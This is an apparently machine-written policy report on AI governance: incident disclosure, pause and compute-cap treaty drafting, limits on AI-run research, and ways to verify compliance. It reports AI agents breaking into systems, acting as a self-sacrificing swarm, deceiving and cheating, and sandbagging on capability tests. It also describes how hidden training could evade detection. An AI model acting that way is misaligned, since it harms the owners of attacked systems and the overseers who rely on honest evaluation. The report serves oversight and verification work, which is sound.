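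The G7 countries tried a standard questionnaire instead. Through their Hiroshima AI Process, developers describe how they manage risk under common headings, and the OECD hosts the answers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the opening question, on how the company classifies risks, by describing its own Preparedness Framework. Such answers help readers compare companies' procedures, but they do not show whether staff followed the procedures or what went wrong. The OECD has been piloting a second version of the form, which could usefully include a question about the number of incidents.

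In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set of AI safety commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that they closely resembled the Seoul commitments on testing for severe threats, openness about models' abilities and limits, and internal safety teams. The Chinese commitments give more attention to data security and open-source models, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on red lines and what companies would do on reaching them. The Chinese pledge may carry more official weight than a voluntary promise would in the United States, because a body under China's industry ministry announced it and earlier industry pledges there had led to regulation. An exchange between the United States and China could start with test methods and known limitations, which companies on both sides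 have already agreed to disclose, but reports about crossing red lines would need new negotiation.

### Objections to disclosure

Some companies and governments will object that reports give away secrets. The objection is serious for details of training, but a notice that an agent entered a hospital's computers need not explain how the agent was built. Belfield adds that companies can avoid problems with competition law by reporting to the public or to a government instead of privately to selected competitors. Some information will still leak, since a rival that received twenty incident reports could learn a good deal about what the sender's agents can do. A government that could not accept this should limit the exchange to cases that affect the other country.

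Reports can also spread dangerous knowledge, so the Paris signatories may withhold sensitive findings. If a model could help make a pathogen, the report could state the type of danger and how confident the testers are, while only a small group of cleared specialists sees the method. For software vulnerabilities, a separate publication deadline already gives the owner time to fix them, and OpenAI's disclosure policy is to avoid public trackers by default.

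The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure replaces action. When OpenAI released six incident reports in September, one of its research leads, Kai Chen, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". Publishing the reports did not itself slow development. Reports can still lead to easy improvements, since many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a number of these incidents. To get more, states could write a consequence into the undertaking. For instance, if agents from one country broke into foreign systems three times in a year, its government would have to meet the other parties within 30 days and say whether it would restrict the kind of test that led to the break-ins, and if not, why not.

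## Drafting a pause or a limit on development

A government that agrees to restrict AI development has to impose the restriction on companies, and perhaps on its own laboratories. An order to "pause frontier AI" would be too vague, because a company could not tell whether it may finish a training run already under way, retrain last year's model for a new task, or keep selling access to its existing models. Drafters have to specify the restricted activity, the level at which the limit applies, and what starts and ends it.

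### The company leaders' call to slow down

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. No leading laboratory paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the idea made little sense then, because the models were too simple for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

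By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like members of a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

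The essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

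*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised access for outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too.

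These statements are useful to a government because they make it harder for the companies to call a limit absurd, but they do not specify what the limit should cover. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means. A state could limit large training runs, particular abilities, the use of AI in AI research, or the supply of computing power, and each choice would leave different kinds of development unrestricted.

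### Training above a compute threshold

The most detailed draft of a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep the limits in place for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades.

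| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |
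| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would defeat verification | Prohibited |
| Safe, specialised AI, such as self-driving cars | Exempt |

Without the separate limit on further training, a company could take the best existing model and keep improving it. Clusters of the permitted size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Limiting clusters to this size supports the main ban, because sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But they would need only 18 days to perform 10^22, so a small hidden cluster could still carry out training that requires approval.

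A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is much stricter than a freeze. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that much compute in training, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A state that wanted only to hold the frontier where it is would set a much higher one. *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length argument against building superintelligence, would require American companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and ControlAI would require a licence at the same level.

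A compute limit applies to any large training run, whatever its purpose, and lets a government stop one before a dangerous model exists. But training compute does not account for everything a model can do, because developers can also let it use more computation while it works on a question. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, thinks this practice has probably sped up progress in general abilities. A model could therefore become more capable in use without any change in the training compute that the treaty counts.

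A clause could read: "No party shall allow anyone under its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, including all later training and the training of any model on which it is based." The parties would also need a rule for counting operations. Companies can do the same training with less precise numbers, so Scher and colleagues count the total operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

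### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

Better methods erode a fixed cap on compute, as multiple warheads eroded the freeze on launchers. If training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap C allows after t years what

C × g^t

would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for g, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. The study's margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 5. If AI has since begun to speed up AI research as much as Amodei believes, the figure may now be higher, so the table also includes 10.

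| Yearly gain (g) | What the cap allows after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until it allows twice as much | Time until it allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the original | 4 times | 32 times | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3 | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 8 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 5 times | 25 times | 3,125 times | 5 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times | 4 months | 12 months |

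The last two columns give the review dates. Parties that could tolerate no more than a doubling would have to review the cap after eight months if g is 3, and after five months if g is 5. A yearly review would be frequent by the standards of arms control, but under the central estimate it would allow a threefold increase. By January 2027, two years of progress at that rate would let a developer match DeepSeek-R1 with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the strictest proposed cap.

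The parties could instead lower the cap automatically, dividing it by three each year, but this would work only for a while. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years and cover training that the original draft left unrestricted. The permitted cluster would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

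They propose limits on research for this reason, though they concede that such limits are "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also fear sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7. Another invention of that size would bring almost two years of expected progress at once. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far fewer chips.

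Limits on research seem necessary for a halt meant to last decades, because no compute cap would stay effective that long without them. A one-year pause can omit them if the parties accept that the cap will lose some effectiveness and set an early review. The parties would then avoid the hardest drafting problem in the proposal, which is how to forbid work on more capable general models without also forbidding much of computer science.

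### Named capabilities

A state could also prohibit models with specific abilities, however they are trained, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen or to break into well-defended networks without help. This rule would cover dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay under a compute cap, while allowing large models that are harmless.

The disadvantage is that testers can measure an ability only once a model has it, and by then somebody could steal the model or it could escape. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A company might also make its models perform badly on the tests that count. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see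 whether hidden ability emerges.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, shows how hard it is to word a limit on development. It defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

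A prosecutor could argue that several models on sale in 2026 already meet the first definition, and nobody could safely test for the second. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison, so vague definitions matter. The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the final definitions may be tighter than those in the summary.

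Scher and colleagues similarly define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised development above the compute limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove only that a company exceeded a limit.

The bill would make the ban permanent and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the regulator would have cabinet rank. The bill had not become law by December 2026. As a domestic measure, it would give other states no rights, but a law of this kind would provide the authority over private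 companies that a president needs to keep an international promise.

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes eventually replacing lists of abilities with a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming month, and the government might require it to stay below 1%. The group calls that limit enormously high. If three companies each had a 1% monthly risk and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. A limit on risk is closest to what a government wants, but it depends on estimates that no one yet knows how to make reliably, and a government could manipulate them to punish a company it disliked.

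A clause about one measurable ability is more realistic for an interim commitment: "No party shall allow the use of a model that, in tests by its national institute with safeguards removed, breaks into the agreed set of protected systems without human help." Developers would have to run the tests several times during training so that they could stop before finishing the model.

### AI research done by AI

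A limit on AI-run research targets recursive self-improvement, the danger that both Burnham and Amodei stress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to prevent the full version of it, in which no human takes part. Such a limit is hard to define because AI has helped to build AI for years, including in harmless ways such as writing code that filters data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. A ban that covered engineering would stop much of the companies' daily work. A ban on research alone would require auditors to decide where engineering becomes research.

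Amodei proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a lag of nine months.

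The alternative is to limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%. Their estimate of its effect can be roughly compared with the estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
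| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year before an "intelligence explosion" |

These figures are highly uncertain, and all come from people at AI Futures Project, who want AI development to slow down. The order of the figures is still informative. Delaying a training run gains little if the researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models came between self-improvement and the point of greatest danger, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

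A waiting period has advantages that the table leaves out. The public may get a model before its maker can use it for research, which gives outsiders time to find its faults. The rule also barely slows a company if its models add little to its research, as sceptics expect, but slows it a great deal if they speed that research up tenfold. A fixed cap on the share of compute used for research, by contrast, gains most of its time early, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour the cap but would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows companies immediately and the lag has more effect later.

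Both rules have loopholes. A company could release many small upgrades and call none of them significant, or pay another firm to produce training data with the newest model. To close these loopholes, a clause could read: "For 90 days after the last change to a model, its developer may not use it to design, program or produce training data for a more capable model, or buy such work from others. Safety testing is exempt." The exemption is necessary but open to abuse, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Nearly all such limits would also need audited accounts of how companies use their chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

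### Growth in computing capacity

The bluntest option is to stop building data centres. A bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced earlier in 2026 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes an AI safety law. An international version could read: "No party shall allow the total capacity of AI data centres on its territory to exceed the level declared on the date of signature."

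A freeze on computing capacity would slow large training runs, automated research and the heavy use of finished models, and officials would not need to know what any chip is computing. But it would not restrict improvements in methods, and existing chips would remain available for a dangerous training run. It would also restrict hospitals and banks that only want to use today's models.

A freeze is also harder to agree on when the parties are rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that made this ratio permanent. It might accept a common ceiling that it had not yet reached, but that would at first bind only the United States. A limit on capacity therefore works better as a supplement to one of the other limits.

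### Starting now or waiting for a warning sign

The proposals also differ on when restraint should begin. Some would impose it immediately, others only after evidence of danger, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the ability to slow down later. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty under which oversight would begin immediately. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

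| Proposal | When restraint starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | When the United States, China and their partners agree | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | When auditors find the risk unacceptable | A judgment that the risk has become acceptable |
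| *Pacing the Frontier* | No pause requested, only the tools for one | Not applicable |
| Amodei's waiting period | After each significantly better model | 60–90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Ban bill by Sanders and Casar | When it becomes law | New federal rules end the pause, while the ban is permanent |

Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The pause would be incomplete from the start, because companies could still write more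 efficient software during it.

An immediate pause does not depend on anyone recognising the right moment to act. Scher and colleagues point out that the field cannot reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. A commitment triggered by a model's abilities may therefore take effect too late. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), for example, would require companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test results on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. But it also cites an estimate that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything at about 210. On the index's older relationship to task length, five points correspond to one doubling of the length of task a model can complete, so a single training run could take a model past both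 scores.

A trigger is easier to accept, because a government that doubts the danger expects never to reach it. The parties can reduce the risk that it takes effect too late by setting it well below the level they fear, say at 190, and by using several signs, any one of which is enough to activate it. They should also agree in advance on who decides whether a sign has appeared. Otherwise, a government whose companies are about to cross the line will have a reason to claim that the test is flawed.

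Some drafts include an escape clause. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a laboratory could promise not to advance faster than it safely can, except if keeping the promise would make it fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". Without the word "demonstrably", any developer that thought itself more cautious than its competitors could use the exception. A state that adopted this wording should have to show its evidence to the other parties before using the exception.

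Building the ability to pause is the least demanding proposal and is compatible with all the others. It can also become a way to postpone the decision on whether to pause. A commitment to build this ability would mean more if it included a rehearsal, such as stopping every training run above the threshold for 48 hours and then restarting it.

### Practical objections to a pause

Critics worry first that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ends. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grows at least fourfold a year. If companies kept building data centres during a one-year pause, and methods improved threefold, the first run afterwards could have 12 times the effective compute of the last one before it. A year's progress would arrive in one step, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study intermediate models. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt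 progress and resume it later in a worse position.

The figure of 12 is probably too high, since developers learn much of what they know from the large runs that a pause would stop. The parties can also let development restart gradually. In this example, they could first cap compute at a third of the old level and then raise the cap by about 40% each quarter. With better methods, the initial cap would allow developers to achieve as much as they did at the old level. Compute would then grow fourfold a year as before, and AI development would stay roughly a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

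A second objection is that states outside the pause will gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Without worldwide enforcement, a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. Supporters of a partial slowdown reply that the United States has more time than this suggests, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

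The American compute advantage offers another reply. Larsen and Dean give an illustrative company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If American companies cut that share to 15% and Chinese companies kept it at 64%, the Americans, with nine times the compute, would still put about twice as much into research in total. Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the American total were split equally among four companies, each would have only about half of China's research compute. A government relying on the national advantage would therefore need some plan for combining its companies' efforts if China combined its own.

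Amodei acknowledges that delay also harms people. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Moving compute out of research would make more of it available to run existing models. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. But a patient whose treatment depends on a better model would still have to wait. Exemptions for specialised medical AI, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, would help some of these patients, provided the specialised systems did not depend on a forbidden general model.

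The economic cost depends largely on how strict the limit is. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced its 14-day waiting period, so investors evidently did not expect the wait to hurt the company. They would probably react very differently to a ban on all new frontier models, because the company's value depends on the expectation of better ones.

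Others object that the leading companies would be writing rules to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, who runs it, asked for the race to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of seeking to stop openly available models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Firms allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could easily also agree to keep out newcomers.

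This objection is strong against a private pact but weaker against a law, because companies have less need to negotiate with one another if a public authority sets the limit. A government can also write rules that restrict the leading companies most. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company behind the frontier could use its newest model immediately. Amodei has also asked for some things that a company seeking protection would not. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

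Finally, a pause may lead developers to work in secret. If it banned only the release of new models, companies could keep improving them internally, where outsiders cannot study them, so the limit has to cover internal models too. Large training runs are difficult to hide, but a few dozen researchers working on better algorithms are not. A government could also move a project into a military laboratory. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that large secret state facilities existed when they wrote, but they expect that governments may build them as they come to see what is at stake, which is a reason to act before they do. The risk of secret work is also a reason to avoid penalties so severe that employees who have broken the rules are afraid to report what they did.

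### What the time would have to be used for

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes three requirements for developing advanced AI safely: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint in building capabilities. Restraint is worth little unless people use it to improve the other two. A government that proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what work it expects, who will do it, and how to tell whether it has succeeded.

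Amodei argues for slowing down now because researchers finally have something to study. He compares safety research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, can deceive, cheat and attack computers. Researchers could recreate the conditions of the July break-ins, change one part of the training at a time, and find out which changes make agents respect their limits. They would then need to show that the improvement holds in situations that are new to the agents and chosen by outside testers. Without that step, developers might only have taught the models to pass a familiar test.

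The companies have commercial reasons to spend the time on work other than safety research, so the agreement should reserve resources for it. AI Futures Project proposes that companies eventually devote 25% of their compute to safety research and publish the results. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would have to share what it learned with its competitors. It suggests starting at 5%, in case most of the research improves capabilities anyway.

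Other work would be useful even if alignment stayed unsolved. Companies could protect their models better against theft, which would keep a pause from helping whoever steals them. Engineers could build the hardware for checking data centres. Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions tighter security around biological laboratories as another use of the time. These tasks have clearer end points than alignment, because an official can check whether a company has fixed a known weakness but has no comparable way to check whether a future model will be trustworthy.

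People who favour restraint disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei believes one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making it very small will take many years. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly during a shorter pause, since the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy.

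A one-year pause is easiest to defend if its sponsors promise what a year can deliver: better security, independent tests of the failures already seen, and working equipment for verifying compliance with a longer agreement. If they promise to solve alignment in that time, they will probably have to choose at the end between admitting failure and declaring success too early. If the companies spend the year stockpiling chips and data for the restart, the public will have borne the burden of the delay and gained very little safety.

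## Checking compliance with the means already available

A government that agrees to limit training needs evidence that other parties' declared data centres are doing only permitted work, and that those parties have no large undeclared data centres. Ruling out undeclared sites is harder, because inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about.

Most methods of checking compliance start with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, since frontier AI requires it. Very few factories make the chips, whereas people can copy data and algorithms unnoticed.

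| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | When states could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use | Hardly | Now |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads at particular sites | Moderately, since utilities must share customer data | Now, where utilities cooperate |
| Chip sales records | How many chips exist and who owns most of them | Moderately, since they contain commercial information | Now, with gaps |
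| Declarations | What each state admits to having | Slightly | Now |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Very | Now, with the host's permission |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Breaches of almost any rule, including hidden projects | Very for the staff involved | Now, with uncertain results |
| A register that follows each new chip from the factory | Where new chips go | Moderately | Perhaps one or two years |
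| Sensors and network taps fitted to existing data centres | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Very, unless the data stay confidential | Perhaps one or two years for first use |
| New reporting features inside chips | What each chip computes | Depends on the design | Several years |

The dates for devices assume a serious effort and refer only to first use. A device would need much more testing before anyone could rely on it against a state determined to cheat.

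### What a training run looks like from outside

To complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a developer needs chips that together perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the power for servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts.

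| Training run over 90 days | Chips | Power | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Probably, unless the operator hides it well |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | No |

The power figure is realistic. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its computing equipment uses 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100.

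The largest sites are far bigger than the example requires. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for computing in September 2026. On the assumptions above, it could do about 21 such runs at once. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. It could do one run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. A state checking a cap at this level would therefore need to know what sites like these are computing, as well as where they are.

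### What satellites and electricity records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips. The main clue is cooling. A site of this size may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. At a hundredth of the size, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

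The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not include operators who were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

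Electricity records can help identify data centres by revealing loads that hardly change between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also have such loads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even at a known data centre, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

Satellites are also poor at showing who is using a site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. A data centre can also change its purpose without changing its appearance, unlike the missile launchers that satellites counted under SALT I. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using satellite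 images alongside other methods of verification.

Better training methods weaken a compute cap and also make dangerous runs harder to detect. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 10,700 in a year, close to the limit of satellite detection. The Institute for Progress thinks efficiency may improve at least tenfold a year, in which case the chips needed would fall to that limit in about six months.

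### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A developer might spread one training run across many small sites, but it would still need to get the chips, and almost all advanced ones come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

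Existing records cover most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. If those million performed like the chips in the example, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the total.

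A register that followed every new chip would stop this gap from growing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan includes tracking 98.5% of chips, with verification technology expected to take one or two years to develop. Even if this ambitious target were met, the untracked 1.5% of today's chips would be about 300,000, enough for nine of the runs in the example. A register would therefore limit the size of hidden sites but could not replace the search for them.

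Renting also makes compliance harder to check. The Institute for Progress reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, rented through a cloud service. A register could correctly place all those chips in Thailand without showing that a Chinese company was using them. To show this, cloud companies would have to identify their largest customers and report how much computing each one bought. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such audits as novel.

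### Declarations, visits and people who talk

If a state declares its large data centres, with the number of chips and the power supply at each, the other parties can check the declaration against satellite images, sales records and electricity use. To hide a site, the state would have to make all these records match its false declaration. If the other parties find the site, the omission is itself a breach, even if they don't yet know what the chips were used for.

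Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, if governments let them in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. A cheaper option is a live video tour in which the auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive.

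Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to solve this with "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records for possible violations. The scheme would not require inventing anything, since companies already keep most of this information for their own use.

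Whole-lab inspection is the most informative method available now. It could check a ban on AI-run research, which counting chips cannot do. But it covers only companies that inspectors know about, and a government intending to cheat would try to move the forbidden work elsewhere. Inspection would also require Washington and Beijing to open their most valuable companies to each other. The Institute for Progress also thinks an agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, but sees this as a reason to develop less intrusive methods first.

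Employees may reveal what inspectors miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10%, or less if the government has chosen them for loyalty. Whistleblowers would need a confidential way to reach inspectors and protection from their own government. Baker and colleagues also want whistleblower programmes to be narrow, so that people can report breaches without disclosing unrelated secrets.

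### Devices that report what chips are doing

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check a chip's work from outside. A sensor recorded the electric current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip over 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned only from examples of permitted work, here answering users' requests or standing idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of forbidden training, including training that the operator had disguised in five different ways.

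Kimpson also ran the program continuously on recordings from a single day. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted jobs, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites trained their programs on examples of forbidden work instead. These programs recognised ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% for one disguise that was not among the examples.

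These results are encouraging, since Scher and Thiergart had expected that classifying work by power use would be difficult when a state was trying to cheat. But Kimpson tested only one chip running a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If an operator contaminates that recording, the sensor can miss forbidden training without showing any fault. Inspectors can test the sensor with known training work, but this exposes only some of the failures.

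Another kind of device would monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that computes a short digital fingerprint of all this traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result is the same. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre.

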